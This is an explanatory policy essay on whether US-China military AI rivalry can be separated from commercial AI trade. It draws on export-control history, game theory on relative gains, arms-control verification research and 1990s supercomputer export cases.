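# Can policy separate military AI rivalry from commercial AI competition?

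## The claim that military and commercial AI are two different contests

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI) that their armed forces want for intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, and that their companies want to sell to the rest of the world. Many people describe the military rivalry as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and the commercial rivalry as positive-sum, meaning that both sides can come out ahead. This view leads to the advice that governments should handle the two separately, guarding the military side closely and letting the companies trade.

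Events in November 2026 fit badly with the view that military AI is a zero-sum contest while commercial AI can benefit both countries. On 16 November the US tightened its commercial restrictions when the Commerce Department filed a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back from a summit in Shenzhen, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said that agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

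On a narrow reading, both can hold at once, because Washington can promise to keep a person in charge of major military operations and still deny Chinese firms its chips. But in the same interview Bessent said that American AI labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. By that reasoning, a commercial lead is a security measure. Two months earlier, when Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

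### Terms

A technology with both civilian and military applications, such as AI, is called dual use. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a bank to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Spillover is the movement of technology, skill or money between civilian and military work, in either direction. American defence policy has counted on it. Emily Kilcrease, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told a conference of the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney that American security came to depend on American companies being the best in the world, so that their technology could be "spun back into the military".

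A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, which can mislead because most writers use it only for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips" (BIS, 2026), it meant the AI chips that companies already buy and rent.

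BIS also issues export licences. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a product abroad, and shipping without a required licence is an offence. An item-based control depends on what the product is. A chip above a set computing performance needs a licence to go to China, whether the buyer is a hospital or an army. An end-use or end-user control depends on the purpose or the buyer, so a hospital may get a chip that an army may not. The November measure on data centres is an end-use control, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China and certain other countries. Because the test is where the customer comes from, the measure applies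 whether the data centre serves a Chinese video game maker or a Chinese missile maker.

### Keep the arenas apart

One answer to the problem is that military and commercial AI are separate enough, and that the damage comes from calling everything a race. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, by Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong, makes this case with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a race, they argue, two players compete for a prize that only one of them can have. AI models are different because one person's use leaves nearly as much for the next. A company can still shut people out of a model, as OpenAI did with users in China. But anyone can run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own machines, because DeepSeek publishes them under open licences.

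Babic and Wong prefer to compare AI to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them, or a rabbit, which either can catch alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. If both go for the stag, neither gains by switching, since his payoff would fall from 3 to 1. If both go for rabbits, neither gains by switching alone, since his payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), and both hunters prefer the one where they share the stag. But they may settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. With these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if he thinks the chance that the other will join him is above one in three.

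In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the stag represents both the shared gains from commercial AI and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation after one side overrates the threat from the other. They think that opponents of chip sales to China overlook cheaper electronics for American households and the leverage that Washington gets when the world depends on American technology. They want talks to take place in international institutions that can settle disputes. Their model does not account for a country that cares how much its rival gains.

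Xiao Qian, the second-in-command of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a related argument in *Beyond the AI Race*. She writes that the idea of a race hides how far the two countries' AI industries still depend on each other, puts speed ahead of safety, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as attacks. She proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". She would protect safety work, such as exchanges on testing methods and joint exercises on system failures, from both military and commercial rivalry and let the rivalry continue, which is not quite the same as separating the military contest from the commercial one. In September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, advised governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before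 a dialogue. The November chip rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, draws the line closer to the one between military and civilian AI. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), she argues that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", that is, treating it as a security matter. She extends the warning to cloud services, open-source models and the movement of researchers. She wants the two governments to compare methods for testing models and report accidents to each other. However, she does not want China to accept American test results as an international standard or let foreign auditors examine model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In an August interview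 with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she said she did not expect much cooperation on military uses or advanced chips.

This claim predates today's models. In 2019 Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, wrote in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* that Chinese money and American research already linked the two countries' AI industries, and that patients in both would gain from a better system for predicting cancer. In New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) he complained that Washington's attention to weapons crowded out the civilian uses that would build economic power. He opposed sweeping export controls and wanted the government to target theft instead, through more FBI investigations and sanctions on the Chinese organisations responsible. In support, he cited R. David Edelman of MIT, who thought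 that telling military from civilian uses of AI in export rules "may be impossible". Sherman took this difficulty as a reason for fewer controls, though others who accept the same premise want more.

### The same models, chips and engineers serve both

*Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026) makes one of the strongest recent versions of the opposing case. CNAS opens by saying that Chinese advanced AI systems "pose a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own. These developers have large civilian businesses. Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot, for example, passed 50 million daily users during a single Lunar New Year holiday. CNAS is concerned about where the technology goes next. It writes that the Chinese Communist Party regards these companies' AI as "essential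 to its military modernization" (CNAS, 2026), and the developers release their models with open weights, so anyone, including an army, can download and run them. On this view, a chatbot's popularity is no reassurance, because its users bring in money and give engineers practice, and both go into the next model.

Some defenders of tight controls expect the first country to build AI well beyond human ability to gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else. If they are right, work on frontier models is military work whoever pays for it. Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm with a practice in China, rejects this argument in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He calls the advantage theoretical, and wrote in early 2026 that no army was known to have a generative model that gave it a new and decisive capability. He also pointed out that the AI companies working openly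 with armed forces were mostly American. That point also weakens the case for two separate contests, since it is an example of commercial models reaching an army.

For some 75 years, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), US export controls have covered "ostensibly civilian items" that could strengthen an adversary's industry and thereby its military. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, wrote in 2019 that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, quote this sentence with approval, although they reject the "arms race" label.

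The most sweeping trade advice from this side is to decouple, which means separating the American and Chinese economies. Oren Cass, executive director of the think tank American Compass, titled his contribution to a set of responses that Brookings published in 2023 "De-risking is insufficient—Decoupling is essential". De-risking means reducing dependence on China only where it is dangerous. This side also wants to close gaps in export controls. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, complained that cloud computing gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions, Tang reported, and the House has passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called controls essential to slowing China's development. The commission that refused to separate AI from strategic competition still saw value in official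 talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military uses and AI in the command of nuclear weapons, much as Washington and Moscow held arms control talks during the Cold War.

### Small yard, high fence

An intermediate position is to restrict only the most dangerous items and allow ordinary trade in the rest. Its slogan is "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of technologies that a government restricts, and the height of the fence is how hard it is to get them out.

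Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase "small yard, high fence" famous, but he did not invent it. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Trump's first term, credits it to Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. In April 2010 Gates told a group of business executives that the Cold War export control system harmed national security because it failed to protect crucial American capabilities and made it nearly impossible to share equipment quickly with allies, according to *Gates Proposes Revamp of Export System* (2010). The Obama administration's remedy was "higher walls around fewer, more critical items", as quoted in Goodman's *Higher or Weaker Walls Over Sensitive U.S. Arms Exports?* (2020). The image began as a case for restricting fewer items in a debate about arms exports, and by the time of the Brookings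 paper people were using it to discuss Chinese technology companies.

Triolo dates what he calls the "Sullivan Doctrine" to a series of speeches in the autumn of 2022. The fullest version came in April 2023, when Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, promised that export controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". He said trade would continue, noting that trade with China had set a record the year before. He also wanted open lines of communication with Beijing and joint work on climate, health, food and economic stability, but he did not include AI among these areas. Eighteen months later he still defended the approach and warned against a return to "the Cold War paradigm of almost no trade", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of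 decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024).

Sullivan himself acknowledged the weak point. Asked about the ties between Chinese companies and their government, he called the issue "a difficult conundrum" because Chinese policies link the country's big industrial companies to its security apparatus, according to Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023). People who think policy cannot separate military from commercial AI base their argument on this link.

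People who accept the "small yard, high fence" slogan also disagree about what the fence should do. As Kilcrease recalls it, the original idea was for the United States to stay only one or two generations ahead, so that older products could be sold to civilian buyers in China as newer ones appeared. Triolo describes Sullivan's version as aiming for the largest possible lead. It also named biotechnology and green technology as security concerns alongside advanced computing, and the small yard "became quite wide". CNAS (2024) found a contradiction in the strategy's aim of changing the geopolitics of technology without upending the world economy.

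The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis has published opposing proposals for fixing the export controls. Triolo would let China buy more, with regularly reviewed limits that rise as the technology advances. He thinks Beijing would be readier to talk about AI governance if Washington defined national security more narrowly. *America's Technology Siege Is Working* locates the problem in enforcement, because smugglers have evaded the controls by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. It favours chips whose location the authorities can verify.

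In November 2026, Bessent said the United States did not want to decouple from China, only to "de-risk". The two governments had proposed tariff cuts on some $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence. They had ordered few, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

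## When a rival's commercial gain becomes a military loss

Babic and Wong's two hunters care only about their own share of the stag, but governments also care how much a rival gains, because a richer rival can buy more weapons. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over how much this matters. Their debate underlies today's claim that commercial AI can benefit both the United States and China while military AI cannot.

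### Relative gains

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off it is than with no deal, while its relative gain is how much more it gets than its partner. If a trade agreement is worth 3 to one country and 5 to another, both gain in absolute terms, but the first loses 2 relative to the second.

Realists explain world politics by the competition of states for security under anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can enforce an agreement. Liberal institutionalists accept that anarchy makes cooperation harder, but they think states can still cooperate with the help of international institutions. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood the effects of anarchy. States fear that a partner will cheat, but also that an honest partner will gain more and become stronger. He wrote that a state's fundamental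 goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", as Lieshout quotes him. A state may therefore walk away from an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains.

The stag hunt can illustrate the effect. If the payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0, but each hunter also loses k points for every point he is behind the other and gains k for every point he is ahead, then a hunter should go for the stag only if he thinks the chance that the other will join him is above (1 + k)/3. That threshold is one in three when k is 0, as found earlier, and one in two when k is 0.5. Once k reaches 2, he should not go for the stag however likely he thinks the other is to join him.

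*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepted Grieco's point for a world of two states, where concern for relative gains does impede cooperation and gives good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The concern matters much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a stag hunt, for example, the hunters can still settle on sharing the stag with k at 0.5. The concern also fades as the number of competitors grows. Critics questioned Snidal's assumptions, and in 1993 he offered a further proof that this last result did not depend on them. So relative gains matter most if AI is a contest between Washington and Beijing alone, and less if other countries' chips, models and customers count for much.

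Both camps had traced their disagreement to what states want. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced it to the circumstances states face, above all the cost of war. When that cost is too high for either side to consider fighting, a rival cannot use its larger gain against the other state, and cooperation is possible. The same gain is a danger when war is a real option. Many of the differences between the two schools are then special cases of one model. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons should make the United States and China less anxious about each other's trade profits, unless one of them expects AI to disable the other's nuclear deterrent.

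Some disputes offer no mutual gain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of China keeping something that India wants. Accepting the status quo is a loss for India, even if goodwill follows, because the two countries are dividing something fixed. Trade differs because it can increase the total to be divided.

### Trade that strengthens an enemy

Gowa (1989), in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, responded to writers who had explained the scarcity of open markets by treating trade as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country is tempted to put up tariffs. She thought they had missed the most important factor, which she called security externalities. An externality is an effect on people outside a bargain, such as smoke from a factory, and a security externality is the effect of a commercial exchange on the military balance. Trade makes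 both economies more efficient, which frees resources for arms, and any danger this creates extends to people outside the bargain. For example, a company that sells chips to a hostile country keeps the profit but puts its whole country at risk.

Grieco expects states to worry about almost any partner that pulls ahead, but for Gowa much more depends on who the partner is, because trade with an ally strengthens a state's own side. She expected markets to open more easily in a world of two great powers, partly because allies there cannot threaten to leave as credibly. Trade figures for the eighty years from 1905 fit the idea that allies trade more freely with each other. Other statistical studies have found otherwise, and Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, set out to explain the inconsistent results.

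Trade can also change how much countries spend on arms. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two adversaries that compete over productive resources. Trade gives each a reason to arm less, whatever the other's level of arms. If the two countries have similar resources, they get the ordinary gains from trade and also waste less on conflict. If their resources differ enough, trade can lead one of them to arm more, in which case trade may not leave both better off.

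### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not measure any real trade. Countries A and B trade with each other, and their commercial gains are gA and gB. A share s of each country's gain turns into military strength. The weight of the military contest, w, is how much a point of military advantage matters compared with a point of income. The payoffs are:

A: gA + w(sA·gA − sB·gB)

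B: gB + w(sB·gB − sA·gA)

Suppose trade is worth 3 to A and 5 to B, and A turns a fifth of its gain into military strength (sA = 0.2). The outcome then depends on sB and w.

| sB | w | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −1.8 | 9.8 | 8 |

The total is always 8, because whatever A loses in the military contest B gains. Trade is positive-sum in every row, but A would be better off without it in the last row. Raising sB or w alone is not enough to cause this.

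A loses when its payoff falls below zero, so when gA + w·sA·gA is less than w·sB·gB. That can be written as:

w·sB·gB > gA(1 + w·sA)

In the last row, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4.2. With w at 2, A loses if B turns more than 42 per cent of its gain into military strength. If both countries convert the same share s, A's payoff simplifies to gA − w·s(gB − gA), which is its own gain minus a penalty for falling behind. This is Grieco's concern, with w·s in place of k.

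Many arguments about selling AI technology to China concern these quantities. Babic and Wong emphasise gA, what Americans gain. Triolo doubts that AI gives any army a decisive edge. If he is right, w is low. People who want tighter controls often point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of joining civilian and military research and industry, as a reason to expect a high sB.

Refusing to trade helps A only if B cannot replace much of its gain elsewhere. In the last row, suppose that a third country could supply B with goods worth 4 of B's 5 points. If A refuses to trade, it gives up its own 3 points while B keeps most of its military gain, so A's payoff is −4.8, compared with −1.8 if it trades. Refusal is better for A only if the third country can replace less than 1.5 of B's 5 points.

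A government may also try to restrict only the goods that strengthen the rival's forces. Suppose such a control cuts sB from 0.6 to 0.2 and lowers each country's commercial gain by one point. A's payoff rises from −1.8 to 1.2, while B's falls from 9.8 to 4.8, which gives B a strong reason to evade the control or retaliate. Their combined payoff falls from 8 to 6. In these terms, policy can separate military from commercial AI to the extent that it can lower sB without reducing gA and gB much.

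### Accidents and winner-takes-most markets

The example assumes that the military contest is zero-sum, which is no longer true if the contest can cause an accident that hurts both sides. Suppose that a military AI race gives A a gain of 2 and B a loss of 2, but also brings a risk of accidents with an expected loss of 3 for each. A ends up with −1 and B with −5. If the two governments could reduce the expected accident loss to 1 each, both would be better off by 2, and A would be just as far ahead. Rivals can therefore both gain from preventing accidents, even if they agree on nothing else. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) makes a related argument that a country that wins the race to very advanced AI with a system it cannot control faces the same catastrophe as the loser.

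Commercial competition is not always positive-sum either. Suppose that AI companies in two countries compete for a market worth 10, and the leader takes 9 and the follower 1. If each country's companies spend 4 on the contest, the leader nets 5 and the follower −3. If each spends 6, the leader nets 3 and the follower −5, a combined loss of 2. These figures exclude customers' gains, which could easily make the total positive. Dasdan lists possible waste, including duplicated research and bidding wars for talent, but notes that duplicated spending does not by itself prove that everyone would prefer to coordinate. He also gives a reason to doubt that any lead will last, since the spread of reasoning ability through DeepSeek's smaller published models in early 2025 suggested to him that followers can catch up.

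### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

How much a government can restrict without giving up ordinary trade depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied a similar problem in arms control, in which states negotiate limits on weapons. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so they sorted technologies by two more specific properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they need different development and production, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Warships were once easy to distinguish from cargo ships because only warships carried heavy guns and armour. Uranium enrichment is harder to distinguish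 because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

Integration is how widely a country uses a technology across its armed forces and its civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but its main civilian use is setting off avalanches safely.

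If outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need closer inspection to catch cheating. But inspection becomes dangerous when the technology is highly integrated, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call these the detection and disclosure problems, which combine to give four situations.

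| Distinguishability | Integration | What to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The technology puts few obstacles in the way of a deal | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Low | Low | A deal is possible with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | A deal is possible with limited inspections or none | Warships and aircraft |
| Low | High | A "dead zone", where any adequate inspection reveals too much | Cyber weapons |

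Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 episodes. Drones, for example, moved into the dead zone after 2006, once commercial competition had made small ones cheap and common. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. They scored the episodes themselves, rating 23 as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. They do not claim that technology alone decides whether states make a deal.

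Vaynman and Volpe's histories show that military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the Americans and Soviets tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launching facilities. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened underground silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Other scholars credit the agreement more to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts in 1971 pointed to physical differences between the rockets.

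Military spacecraft became harder to distinguish from civilian ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection, because military and civilian spacecraft then looked different. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with others, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that the information disclosed by cooperative checks could "create an unacceptable risk".

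Governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because the nuclear industry is separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of their defences.

The dataset leaves out technologies that are only parts of weapons or means of making them, including computer chips. Vaynman and Volpe still give semiconductors and high-performance computers a rough score in their appendix, rating both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They excluded such technologies partly because states gain little from mutual restraint over them, so counting the lack of treaties as evidence would have overstated the support for the theory. The appendix describes one attempt to police the means of production. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate general-use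 machinery from weapons-making machinery in German factories. Many machines could do both, and Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Germany accepted repeated surprise inspections only because it had lost the war.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose buried in the code, and expect AI to spread through both armies and economies. A state that let inspectors examine its AI systems could give away secrets about much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour, whose effects outsiders can observe, instead of rules on possession. But others can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

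In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the military and civilian applications of general-purpose systems "nearly indistinguishable" and think that arms control covering all AI would probably fail. They make an exception for projects to build superintelligence, in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability.

Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' premise that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, and assume that governments know this. They argue that each government would then see the other's project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of its system, or find that the few people controlling it had become too powerful for democracy to restrain. Both governments should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence.

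They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above one in nine, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. They also give an example of a government without that trust, which sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it waits. If it regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will build.

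Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. The technology would also not yet be part of the economy, so inspectors would learn little about anything else, especially if governments kept the project's computers separate from those running military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

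Companies already build very large data centres for commercial models, and satellite photographs of one don't show what its owner means to train there. If superintelligence arrives as the next version of a model that banks and armies already use, it will be integrated into both from the start. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, their line separates the most powerful projects from all other AI, not military from commercial work.

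Dasdan goes further and calls the military and civilian uses of AI "inseparable". He argues that both rely on the same models, training methods and hardware, so a government that restricted military AI would have to restrict economic AI too, which would greatly reduce productivity. He adds that developers could always present their work as civilian. He grants that specialised chips and large data centres are partly observable. He describes his comparison of AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as his own qualitative assessment.

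Trade may still be worth the risk even if military and commercial AI are inseparable in this sense. If every civilian advance adds something to military strength, s is above zero for every product, but it may be tiny for a translation app and large for a system that finds flaws in software. A country loses from trade only when the military effect outweighs its own gain. Organisations can also deliberately keep civilian and military work apart. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes that institutions disclose military funding and separate civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money. One reason is the law of war, under which a civilian object that contributes effectively to military action can become a lawful target. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre serving both civilian and military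 customers.

Chips might help verify what they are used for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could block training on certain dangerous biological data on ordinary chips, confining that work to controlled facilities. More speculatively, a device might detect that it was running a military drone and lock itself. Governments may not always need such devices, because their intelligence services may already know where the other side's military facilities are, but some dangerous uses might not need a facility that anyone could spot.

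*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical about verification. Nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens, and research into the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Hardware checks would avoid part of this problem, because counting chips or recording computing use is closer to a physical measurement, but they would provide much less information about what the finished model can do.

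Unlike a treaty, an export control does not need a rival's consent, because a government can restrict its own companies' sales. But the same two properties affect how well it works. When military and civilian uses look alike, officials struggle to enforce a rule based on the buyer's purpose. A rule based on the product itself blocks many harmless buyers if the product is used across the economy.

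## Supercomputer exports in the 1990s: one limit for civilian buyers, another for military ones

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced export rules for powerful computers. For sales to 50 countries, including China and Russia, whether a company needed a licence depended on both the computer's speed and the buyer. The rules took effect in January 1996, and the separate limits for civilian and military buyers lasted until August 2000. These rules are the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, because Washington was trying to let companies sell computing power to a rival's civilians while keeping it from the rival's armed forces.

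### How the two limits worked

The export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating doesn't show how well a computer runs a particular program. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), rated a desktop computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS. The report also described four tiers of countries.

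| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for buyers linked to armed forces or weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

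Officials drew on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000, a level the study had found uncontrollable.

The exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian. It had to work out the machine's rating, screen the buyer and the intended use for military or weapons links, and keep records of each sale. Under the regulations, "knowledge" of a forbidden use included awareness that one was highly probable, and officials could infer knowledge if a company had deliberately ignored the facts. The Commerce Department also published warning signs and invited companies to call when in doubt. With exporters now making most of these judgments,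 the number of licences Commerce approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Companies had difficulty judging whether a buyer was civilian or military, particularly in China, because some of the information they needed was available only to the US government. Resellers made this harder. One manufacturer told GAO that it sold to foreign companies that resold the machines to buyers it did not know, and another had listed the end use of several computers as "resale". Duncan Hunter, who chaired a House subcommittee, argued that even if the buyer was a civilian agency, the Russian or Chinese military could simply take over the computer.

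### Machines that reached weapons laboratories

In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers. Russia had stopped testing nuclear weapons and wanted to simulate the explosions instead. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reported that four of the machines had come from Silicon Graphics in September 1996 and gone to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory had told the company that it would use them to model water pollution from radioactive substances. Silicon Graphics checked that the buyer was not on the U.S. government's list of banned customers and shipped the machines without a licence. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the law required exporters to know their customers.

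The buyer was easy to identify. A government guide for exporters listed nuclear weapons development as Chelyabinsk-70's product line and no civilian products, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*. An export manager at Hewlett-Packard said his company would have applied for a licence for that kind of customer. In October 1996, a month after Silicon Graphics shipped its machines, the Commerce Department refused to let IBM and a Hewlett-Packard subsidiary sell similar ones to Russia. In 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced.

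IBM's Russian subsidiary had less excuse. It began negotiating with another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, in 1995, and IBM applied for a licence in February 1996. The German government, whose approval IBM also needed, refused in May. The subsidiary then opened separate talks with a Russian company connected to the laboratory's agent, and arranged for laboratory staff to see a network of the same kind of computers at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold the company 16 of the computers for about $1.5 million, knowing they would go to the laboratory. They were trucked from the Netherlands, and an employee of the subsidiary helped to install them in November, a month after the Commerce Department had told IBM that it would not grant the original licence. A seventeenth computer followed. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million, the maximum criminal fine, according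 to USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reported that the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters the machines were for oil field research, and that Russia declined to return them.

The Chinese case involved a false identity. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, the order passed to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, which the reseller understood to be an educational body. The computer arrived there in March 1997. When American officials enquired, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any military affiliation. It later said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the Chinese government's commission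 for defence science and industry. The computer was back in the United States by November.

These cases involved different failures. Silicon Graphics accepted a customer's statement that a government guide contradicted, and Sun's reseller apparently did not know who the customer was. IBM's subsidiary knew who its buyer was and sold anyway, so better screening would not have prevented that sale.

### Advance notice and inspections

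Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that took part of the decision back from companies. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. Five government agencies then had ten days to review the sale, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required Commerce to inspect every such computer after delivery, including those sold without a licence.

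The agencies caught some doubtful sales through the advance notices. GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1999) reviewed the law and counted 938 notices in a little over 13 months. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and objected to 101, and the other nine notices were incomplete. Commerce approved licences for 16 of the 101, refused six and returned 79 applications without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Sometimes the exporter then supplied a slower computer that needed no licence. Nine objections concerned customers that had already received American computers without a licence. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 of the objections, including 29 to sales to Chinese telecommunications organisations, which it thought had close ties to the army.

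The inspections worked much less well. In the first year after the law passed, American companies exported 390 computers above the threshold to tier 3 countries, and Commerce inspected 104 of them. It checked 21 of the 33 in Russia, 20 of the 29 in India, and one of the 191 in China.

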